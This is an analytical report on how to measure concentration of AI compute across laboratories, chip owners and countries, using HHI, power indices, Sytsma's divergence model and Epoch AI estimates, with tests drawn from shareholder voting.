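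The members of a winning bloc might also fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal holders outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this problem among the winners of a political struggle. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, that AI might make promises enforceable, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off. Some blocs might take the risk anyway.

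Davidson's other argument concerns unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every economy on the planet. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, their shares would not change, but a leader with 90% of output could make a temporary lead permanent. The leader's share would rise only if a larger country could claim a more than proportional share, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

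Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later revised the essay to say that the relevant AI would be more advanced, which makes fast doubling more plausible.

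### RAND's model of feedback between gaps

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) splits growth into several parts that feed one another. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which feedback widens an initial lead until the follower has no feasible policy that can restore balance, barring a large outside shock. A modest lead could produce this regime, as could Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

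The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, and each bloc's output depends on capital, technology and effective labour. Each variable is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs: x for the quality of technology, z for how widely AI is in use, h for hardware capacity, c for capital and y for income. A value of zero means parity. The gaps change according to

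dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

- The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start.
- Each λ sets how a gap affects its own growth. Negative values mean that followers catch up, and −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up AI research, a dynamic often called an intelligence explosion.
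- β is the rate at which using AI generates experience that improves it, and ρ is the rate at which better AI leads to wider use.
- μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware.
- τ slows the spread of AI when the gap in use exceeds the gap in hardware.

The income gap is y = αc + (1 − α)(x + z), where α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. If hardware is scarce, h replaces z. When capital adjusts quickly, it amplifies the other gaps until y = x + z. When it adjusts slowly, dc/dt = δ(y − c), where δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

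After the head start fades, the remaining coefficients determine whether the gaps close. With fast capital, they close under these conditions:

| Hardware | Conditions for convergence |
|---|---|
| Plentiful | λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ |
| Scarce | λz < τ, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ |

In the first row, a lead can widen even when technology spreads to the follower, if the loop between use and improvement (β·ρ) is stronger than the catch-up forces (λx·λz). Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. In the second row, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows wider use and so better technology. When hardware is plentiful, slow capital delays divergence but cannot prevent it. When hardware is scarce, the conditions for divergence are more complicated because capital becomes part of the loop.

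In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the same small lead grows or fades depending on whether chips limit the use of AI. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, β·ρ (0.08) exceeds λx·λz (0.0225), so the gaps widen, eventually by about 13% a year. With scarce hardware, β·μ (0.01) is less than λx·(λh + μ) (0.015), so the gaps close, but only by about 2% a year.

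### What the 4,000 simulations found

Most of the coefficients are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, across four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment. He classed a divergent run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

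| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges, below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. In this model, the feedback determines whether dominance occurs, and the size of the initial lead affects how soon.

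These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about 62.5% of runs self-reinforcing technology from the start. With his other ranges, a positive λx guarantees divergence when hardware is plentiful. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx and 82 did not. Those are roughly 78% of all runs with a positive λx and about 5% of the others. All but two of the 82 depended on reinvestment in hardware. In the model, economic feedback alone can therefore produce extreme dominance, but it seldom does so within 20 years.

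The upper limit for λx is also weakly supported. To reach 0.5, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would affect the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap. This calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, but λx is a multiplier on the existing gap, so the two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

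In his summary of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. He cautions that the model tracks income, not military power, and leaves out third parties and alliances. Leaving these out matters for any comparison with coalition indices, because no further coalitions can form in a two-bloc model.

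### Why one snapshot cannot distinguish the regimes

Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as a property of interacting economic systems rather than a threshold in one measure of technology. The equations support this description, since their variables are logarithms of ratios and their coefficients determine whether those ratios rise or fall. An index calculated from shares on one date includes none of these coefficients.

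Among the simulated runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. With two holders, that ratio gives an HHI of 5,085, barely above the minimum of 5,000, although the lead was still set to grow. A converging system could have the same HHI on its way back to parity.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. He took the runs that otherwise reached a 100-fold gap and restricted the leader's technology, hardware and use of AI. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 6% of runs with an intelligence explosion and 68% of runs without one. At the highest strength, the figures were 12% and 93%. All of these runs had the same income ratio when the restrictions began, and therefore the same HHI and power indices, even though the restrictions worked far less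 often in runs with an intelligence explosion.

Both accounts are therefore reasons to track the ratio of the leader's compute to its rivals' over time, since a single ratio can't show whether the lead is growing. The HHI is less reliable for this because it also rises when small rivals merge, and a power index might not change at all as the lead grows.

Even a rising ratio can mislead, because in Sytsma's illustrative cases converging and diverging systems follow the same path during the head start and separate only after it fades. An analyst would also need evidence about the feedback. Sytsma suggests monitoring how fast AI spreads through the economy, how much income goes into hardware, and how much models improve through use. For compute, the rate of reinvestment in hardware may be the easiest of these to observe, because companies publish their capital spending.

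### The largest pool that one project can use

Growth models treat a bloc's hardware as a single stock, but a country's chips are spread across many companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the deciding factor in a race to build AGI is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the best American one, not how much compute each country has in total.

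CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. When CSIS was writing, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, which China could match. CSIS thought China could also keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. A cluster of 500,000 would use about 11% of China's projected stock. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might require millions of chips. A run of 3 million would use 65% of the stock projected for 2025, so China's total supply would limit the size of its training runs unless that supply grew.

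The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in 2025. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. No single company came close to its country's total. Google had about 15%, OpenAI between 5 and 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%.

| Holders compared | United States | China | Ratio |
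|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 2024 estimate | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Largest projects, scenario for 2026–27 | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 |

The second row depends on China pooling two thirds of its compute in one national project while American compute stays scattered. If the United States also pooled two thirds, its project would have 50% of the world total and the ratio would return to 5. Pooling existing chips within a country can therefore change the ratio between leading projects more than years of chip production can.

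Researchers disagree about how far ahead one project could get. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology advanced gradually. Sytsma describes sceptics who expect imitation, mobile capital and organisational limits to erode any lead. The forecast share of 15 to 20% of world compute for the leading American project is well short of a majority. Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which a company with much better algorithms can afford to buy most of the world's chips because it uses them more productively. Such a company would still need chipmakers to sell to it and governments to allow the purchases, and a supplier with its own monopoly could demand a large share of the gains.

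Critics also told the AI Futures Project that it had underestimated China's energy supply and research talent. It replied that a lack of chips would constrain China before a lack of power did, at least until 2028, and that compute limits what researchers can test. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000, with every worker as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold. Having two to four times as much talent would therefore do little to offset China's shortage of chips. The group accepted that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

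The best unit of comparison depends on what the compute is used for. Training a frontier model requires one organisation to command a large pool, so the largest project matters most. Many organisations can share the work of running finished models for customers, so a country's total compute is the better guide to how widely AI can spread through its economy. Hardware determines this spread in Sytsma's equations.

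### Algorithms, imitation and the length of a lead

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) distinguished two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can achieve more with the compute it already has. The largest holders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, with smaller ones following later. If everyone gains equally from an algorithm, the ratio between holders does not change.

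The delay implied by a compute ratio depends on the pace of software progress. Sytsma cites an estimate that this progress has recently been equivalent to doubling everyone's compute about every six months. A follower with half the leader's compute and the same algorithms would therefore need about six months to reach the leader's present level, even if neither bought more chips. At a ratio of 1.5 the delay is 3.5 months, and at the national ratio of 5 it is about 14 months. The delays at ratios of 1.5 and 2 are close to the lag of three to six months that the AI Futures Project assumed for China through 2028. The group also observed in 2025 that the big companies in both countries were within about a year of one another, because researchers change jobs, firms publish papers and competitors learn from using each other's models.

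The same delay could become much more serious if AI automated AI research. Sytsma uses estimates in which software progress would then double effective compute every one or two months. A six-month lag would amount to three to six doublings, giving the leader 8 to 64 times the follower's effective compute. Davidson also describes a constant lead in time, but over years rather than months.

It assumes that copying still takes six months. That could be true if the follower's human engineers had to obtain, study and rebuild each new technique while the leader's AI systems were already inventing the next. If followers had comparable AI of their own, or could rent the leader's, copying might speed up along with invention and the ratio might stay near 2. The follower's share of the world's chips could be the same in both cases.

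## The measures computed for laboratories, chip owners and states

Amazon owns many of the chips in one Indiana data centre, and the AI laboratory Anthropic uses them. A list of compute holders could credit these chips to Amazon, Anthropic or the United States, and each choice gives different index values. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates by user, owner and country. All index values below are calculated from those estimates and are not Epoch AI's own findings.

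### What five laboratories use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five American laboratories used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models). Each 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of Epoch AI's simulations.

| Laboratory | Median (thousand H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
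| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the evidence behind these figures varies a good deal in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the estimate from power capacity.

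Anthropic's figure starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about its rival. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly towards the end of the year or paid less for its chips, and it widened the interval to allow for error in the memo.

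For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI started from the parent company's whole fleet. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which roughly 69% was running, and DeepMind used perhaps 46% of that running capacity. Meta owned 2.31 million, with about 74% running and about half of that going to its AI laboratory. The laboratories' shares are largely guesswork, because neither company says how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing advertisements.

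SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs most of its work in two large data centres near Memphis, so its interval is the narrowest. Epoch AI's announcement lists 615,000 H100e for the company, while the documentation lists 635,000. Using the larger figure would lower the HHI of the five from 2,219 to 2,211 and leave their power indices unchanged.

### Five holders and one winning pair

Compute is spread fairly evenly among the five laboratories. The effective number of holders is 4.5 by the HHI and 4.7 by Shannon entropy, out of a maximum of five, and OpenAI has 1.10 times as much compute as DeepMind. The laboratories' HHI of 2,219 is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, but any five holders would exceed that threshold, because their HHI would be 2,000 even if their shares were equal.

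The voting game looks less even. A majority of the five laboratories' compute is more than 3.06 million H100e. OpenAI and DeepMind together have 3.33 million, and no other pair has a majority. Either OpenAI or DeepMind can also win with any two of the three smaller laboratories, but those three cannot win by themselves.

| Laboratory | Share | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
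|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 30% | 0.50 | 28.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 30% | 0.50 | 28.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 13.3% | 0.25 | 14.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 13.3% | 0.25 | 14.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 13.3% | 0.25 | 14.3% |

SpaceXAI has the same power as Anthropic with about half the compute, because no coalition would win by adding Anthropic but lose by adding SpaceXAI instead. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind also gives it no extra power. At a quota of 75%, OpenAI and DeepMind both have a veto, and each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 35%, against 10% for each of the others. A veto requires more than a quarter of the total, and DeepMind has 25.8%.

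Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's rule, which requires a winning coalition to hold together after it wins, selects a different group, made up of DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 3.19 million H100e in total. This coalition holds together only because DeepMind has 28,000 H100e less than its two partners combined. If DeepMind had 2% more, it could remove them both, and the rule would then select DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Both coalitions exclude OpenAI, the leader. However, DeepMind's interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, so a prediction that depends on a difference of 28,000 should be disregarded.

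### How far the results depend on the estimates

If Anthropic had 1.6 million H100e, which is inside its 90% interval, and the other medians were right, the HHI would fall only from 2,219 to 2,217. But OpenAI could then form a winning coalition with either DeepMind or Anthropic, so its Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 30% to 40%. The indices of Meta and SpaceXAI would fall by half.

The table changes one estimate at a time. Apart from the row for Anthropic at 1,600, it uses the ends of Epoch AI's intervals.

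| Estimate changed (thousand H100e) | HHI | Pairs with a majority | OpenAI | DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,219 | OpenAI–DeepMind | 30% | 30% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic 1,600 | 2,217 | OpenAI–DeepMind, OpenAI–Anthropic | 40% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Anthropic 1,717 | 2,227 | OpenAI–Anthropic | 30% | 13.3% | 30% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
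| OpenAI 2,185 | 2,333 | OpenAI–DeepMind, OpenAI–Anthropic | 40% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepMind 1,008 | 2,219 | OpenAI–Anthropic | 30% | 13.3% | 30% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepMind 2,549 | 2,449 | OpenAI–DeepMind, DeepMind–Anthropic | 23.3% | 40% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Meta 606 | 2,341 | OpenAI–DeepMind, OpenAI–Anthropic | 40% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Meta 1,638 | 2,187 | None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

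The power indices do not change at the low ends of the ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic or at either end of the range for SpaceXAI, and the HHIs in these cases are between 2,160 and 2,283.

The HHI stays within about 10% of its base value, while OpenAI's power index ranges from 20 to 40%. Lowering DeepMind's estimate to 1,008 leaves the HHI at its base value of 2,219, but OpenAI with Anthropic becomes the only winning pair. With Meta at the top of its interval, no pair wins and any three laboratories do, so SpaceXAI has as much power as OpenAI with little more than a third of OpenAI's compute. A small change in the estimates could overturn that result, because OpenAI and Meta together would miss a majority by less than 4,000 H100e.

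The leader-to-runner-up ratio is no more reliable. Given the intervals for both laboratories, OpenAI could have had anywhere from half to 2.2 times DeepMind's compute, so the data do not establish which was ahead.

The choice of which compute to count as OpenAI's can affect the index as much as measurement error. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on compute that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's high estimate for this compute is about 25% of OpenAI's fleet, and including it would bring OpenAI to roughly 2.18 million H100e. A 15% increase would be enough for OpenAI to form a winning coalition with Anthropic as well as with DeepMind, raising its index to 40%. Whether the compute should count depends on what the index is for, because it runs OpenAI's products but OpenAI may be unable to move it to research.

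Changing one figure at a time is a crude test because, as Epoch AI notes, errors in different companies' figures can be correlated. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, for example, Google and Meta would probably both own more, and their shares would change less than their totals. Uncertainty about how each company divides its chips internally is a separate source of error, and it accounts for much of the width of DeepMind's and Meta's intervals. Epoch AI publishes its simulation code, so an analyst could sample all five estimates jointly and report how often each pair has a majority, which would be more informative than a single set of power indices.

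### Inference capacity instead of rated speed

Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents a better guide to training than to inference because they leave out memory. It has since built an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through a long task. The assumed workload has 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request.

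The choice of unit changes the shares considerably. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, reports that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while rated speed grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's Blackwell generation had about 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its rated speed. So one H100e of Blackwell chips provided, on average, 2.7 times as much inference capacity as one H100e of other chips.

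This would favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Epoch AI's model of the Nvidia mix implies that Blackwell chips made up about 63% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Nearly half of Anthropic's compute came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and if the rest resembled OpenAI's fleet, Blackwell made up about a third. Applying the mid-2026 averages to those fleets widens OpenAI's lead over Anthropic from 1.5 to about 1.9. The calculation is rough because it gives every other chip the same inference value. The index also describes potential output. When Epoch AI tested it on the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half of the predicted output.

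### Five laboratories or the whole world

The five laboratories are not the only users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that its coverage is so far limited to the largest American developers, partly because Epoch AI knows that industry best. It omits Chinese laboratories, smaller developers, and companies that use AI for video, biology or recommendations. A measure of world dominance should include them in its denominator.

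Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The five laboratories' 6.1 million is 31% of that, but their figures count only chips in operation, while some of the 20 million was still in transit or awaiting installation. Their share should be calculated from the total in operation, which depends on how long installation takes.

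| World total | What it counts | The five laboratories' share | Their contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | all chips sold | 31% | 208 |
| 16 million | running, if installation takes one quarter | 38% | 325 |
| 12 million | running, if installation takes two quarters | 51% | 578 |

The five together probably held less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so no coalition among them had a majority. The last row shows a bare majority because it combines a two-quarter installation delay for the world with a shorter one for Google and Meta. If Google's and Meta's chips also took two quarters to install, DeepMind and Meta would have less compute running, and the five would have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million. Epoch AI also judges that the five probably had less than half. The winning pair of OpenAI and DeepMind had only 17% of all chips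 sold.

Including the rest of the world changes the power indices too. If everyone else is a very small holder, OpenAI has 8.7% of the 20 million H100e and a Shapley–Shubik index of 9%, compared with an index of 30% in the five-laboratory game. That game is extremely sensitive largely because it leaves out everyone else. Small holders fill the gaps in size between possible coalitions, so the index no longer jumps when an estimate changes slightly.

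Google and Meta own a good part of the remaining 69% and use it for other purposes, so it is not really an ocean of small players. Google could give DeepMind more chips without buying any, and an index of current use leaves out that reserve.

The laboratories' share is also growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow 33% faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% in five. At that rate they would pass half after 3.2 years, in early 2029. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, but it shows how quickly the smallest majority coalition could fall to two members. Their growth would have to slow as their share approached 100%.

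### The companies that own the chips

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Analysts call these five companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

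Meta's 2.31 million H100e is about 11.5% of the total, which leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The purchases that Epoch AI describes give an approximate split. Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Amazon for 8 to 9% and Oracle for somewhat less. Microsoft also buys chips from AMD, and Amazon has about 0.9 million H100e of Trainium2. Scaled to sum to 34.5%, these figures suggest about 17.5% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon and 5% for Oracle. These shares are rougher than those for Google and Meta, which are based on medians.

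The remaining 29% belongs to a wide range of owners. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, has about 4% of the world total, and SpaceX has nearly 3%. Chinese companies collectively have just over 5%. Most of the rest probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Treating the whole 29% as an ocean gives these indices at a majority quota:

| Owner | Share | Shapley–Shubik |
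|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | 18% |
| Amazon | 12% | 11% |
| Meta | 11.5% | 10% |
| Oracle | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 29% | 27% |

Each owner's power index is close to its share. Google's index would be one third if its rivals were all very small, so the other large owners reduce it slightly. The owners' indices also change smoothly, which makes them more trustworthy than the laboratories' indices, even though some of the owners' shares are rougher estimates.

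The Banzhaf index gives a different result because it treats the small owners as independent, so their 29% splits about evenly and the hyperscalers decide the outcome. Google then wins with any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and loses only if all three unite against it. Its absolute Banzhaf index is about 0.75, compared with 0.25 for each of the other three and close to zero for Oracle. These values are approximate because CoreWeave and SpaceX are large enough to affect them. Still, whether Google has modest or considerable influence depends mainly on how coordinated the smaller owners are.

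The owners' HHI is about 1,230, well below the 1,800 threshold and not far from the 1,410 that Akimitsu calculated from cloud revenue. The split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is approximate, but whatever it is, the six figures in the table give an HHI between about 1,150 and 1,470, still below the threshold, so long as Google remains the largest owner and the rest are small.

The smallest majority coalition is three companies on any plausible split. Google and Microsoft together have 42.5%, and adding either Amazon or Meta brings the total to 54%. No two companies can have a majority while Google is the largest owner with 25%, and a three-company majority is possible as long as Oracle has less than about 9%.

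OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no power on this list of chip owners because they rent nearly all their compute, while Oracle has 5% of the power without a leading laboratory of its own. Counting chips by owner rather than by user assumes that owners would take them back from their tenants in a contest.

### States

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries received the remaining 18% or so. The estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and figures for domestic production.

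If each government could command every chip on its territory, the United States would be a dictator at a majority quota. Its 72% share of compute is about seven times China's 10% and 2.6 times the share of all other countries combined. The HHI is at least 5,284 (72² + 10²) and at most 5,608, the value if one country held the remaining 18%. An HHI above 5,000 is possible only when one holder has a majority, so the HHI alone is enough to show that there is one.

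A higher quota makes the power indices more informative. The United States still wins alone at a quota of two thirds, but at a quota of 75% it needs another 3%, which could come from China or from a few smaller countries. No coalition can reach 75% without the United States. With China as one large holder and the others as an ocean, the Shapley–Shubik indices are then 0.85 for the United States, 0.01 for China and 0.14 for the others together. China has so little power because the smaller countries can usually supply the missing 3%.

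The American share of new compute was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's annual figures as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. At a majority quota, the United States would have had a power index of 1 throughout. At a two-thirds quota, it would have needed a partner based on the stock accumulated by the end of 2024, but not based on the stock of mid-2026. The HHI rose over the same period, so it tracks the trend better than the power index does, unless one calculates the power index at several quotas.

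Counting chips by owner raises the American share further. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX are all American companies, and together they owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, which probably explains much of the difference from the 72% located in the United States. If the US government could direct American companies' chips anywhere in the world, it would meet a 75% quota alone, but if it could direct only chips on American soil, it would need a partner. At that quota, the extent of its legal authority and physical control therefore matters more than small errors in the count.

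### China's 5, 10 or 14%

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute in Epoch AI's ownership data, while China has about 10% in Epoch's import data. Smuggling probably accounts for most of the gap. The ownership figure leaves out chips that entered China in breach of American export controls, and those chips are still counted in the world total under other owners.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started from court cases and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100e that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and allowed for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the estimated number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handled,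 which gave a median of about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the detection rate, which Epoch AI's main discussion puts between 10 and 80%.

Smuggled chips make up 3.3% of the world total in the median estimate. Adding them to the official figure gives China about 1.7 million H100e, or 8 to 9% of the total (range roughly 7 to 13%). This is consistent with the 10% estimated from import data, although that estimate also covers the first half of 2026. Customs records can capture some of the smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

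Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips that Chinese users can reach remotely as well as those in China, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, is nearly the same.

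| What counts as China's compute | Amount (million H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Owned through official channels, or made in China | just over 1.0 | just over 5% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | about 1.7 | 8–9% |
| All chips that Chinese users can reach, including abroad | 2.8 | 14% |
| Upper end of ChinaTalk's range | 4.8 | 24% |

The American lead shrinks as the definition of China's share broadens. The ratio of the American share to China's is about 7 with China at 10%, 5 at 14% and 3 at 24%. The United States has a majority under every definition. Even if the whole difference between 10% and 24% consisted of chips in the United States, and those chips counted for China instead, the United States would keep 58%. The choice of definition matters more for a race between two leading projects, because rented chips can train models as well as owned ones can. In a conflict,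 the American government or the owner might cut off access to rented chips.

A country's share also depends on whether chips are counted by number or by computing power. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. Rated speed can also understate how useful these chips are. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20, designed to meet American export rules, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but may be better than an H100 for inference. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that went to China count as only 224,000 H100e.

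The ratio between the two countries may continue to grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. That forecast would change if export controls changed or if China legally imported Nvidia chips.

### The measures side by side

The table uses the base estimates and a majority quota. The columns for world users, owners and states assume that unlisted holders are very small, except in the lower limits for the entropy figures, which count them together as one holder.

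The state column is the only one in which almost every measure gives the same answer. For owners and laboratories, the HHI depends heavily on where the list is cut off. The five laboratories have a higher HHI than the world's chip owners, even though three owners can command a majority of all compute and the five laboratories together cannot. García Alba's index, which ignores absolute size, is the same for the laboratories in both columns.

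| Measure | Five laboratories alone | The same laboratories among all users | Chip owners | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holder's share | 28% | 9% | 25% | 72% |
| HHI | 2,219 | at least 208 | about 1,230 | at least 5,284 |
| Effective number, HHI | 4.5 | at most 48 | about 8 | at most 1.9 |
| Effective number, entropy | 4.7 | at least 3.0 | at least 5.3 | at least 2.2 |
| Leader-to-runner-up ratio | 1.10 | 1.10 | about 1.4 | about 7 |
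| Leader against all others combined | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| García Alba's index | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Smallest majority coalition | 2 | more than 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Leader's Shapley–Shubik index | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1 |

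## Tests of rival measures in shareholding, parliaments, electricity, mining pools and world politics

Nobody has observed a struggle for dominance fought with compute, so researchers cannot yet test which measure describes one best. They have been able to observe, at least partly, who prevailed in contests among shareholders, political parties, power companies, Bitcoin miners and great powers. None of these closely resembles the contest people fear over compute, but each bears on an assumption behind the measures.

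### Does an index find the shareholder in control?

A large shareholder can control a company without owning half of it, because thousands of small holders seldom act together. In *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies*, Leech (1985) calculated the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices for 92 sets of shareholdings from about 85 of the largest British companies of 1970–71. In every set, power was more concentrated than ownership, and the ratio of power to shares rose with the size of the holding. At EMI, the largest shareholder had 8.9% of the shares, 9.7% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index and 11.5% by the normalised Banzhaf index.

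This is a result about the indices, since Leech had no separate evidence of who controlled these companies. But one of his regressions is useful to anyone choosing a measure. He related the largest holder's Shapley–Shubik index, divided by its share, to the share itself (p, in per cent) and to the Herfindahl index of the remaining holdings (H, from 0 to 1):

index / share = 0.997 + 0.0113p − 1.15H

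The equation accounts for 99.85% of the variation between companies in the leader's Shapley–Shubik index. The same regression for the Banzhaf index accounts for 67%. When ownership is dispersed, the Shapley–Shubik index can therefore be worked out almost entirely from the leader's share and an HHI of the other shareholders. The regression leaves out most companies with a shareholder above 20%, because Leech's approximation was too inaccurate for them.

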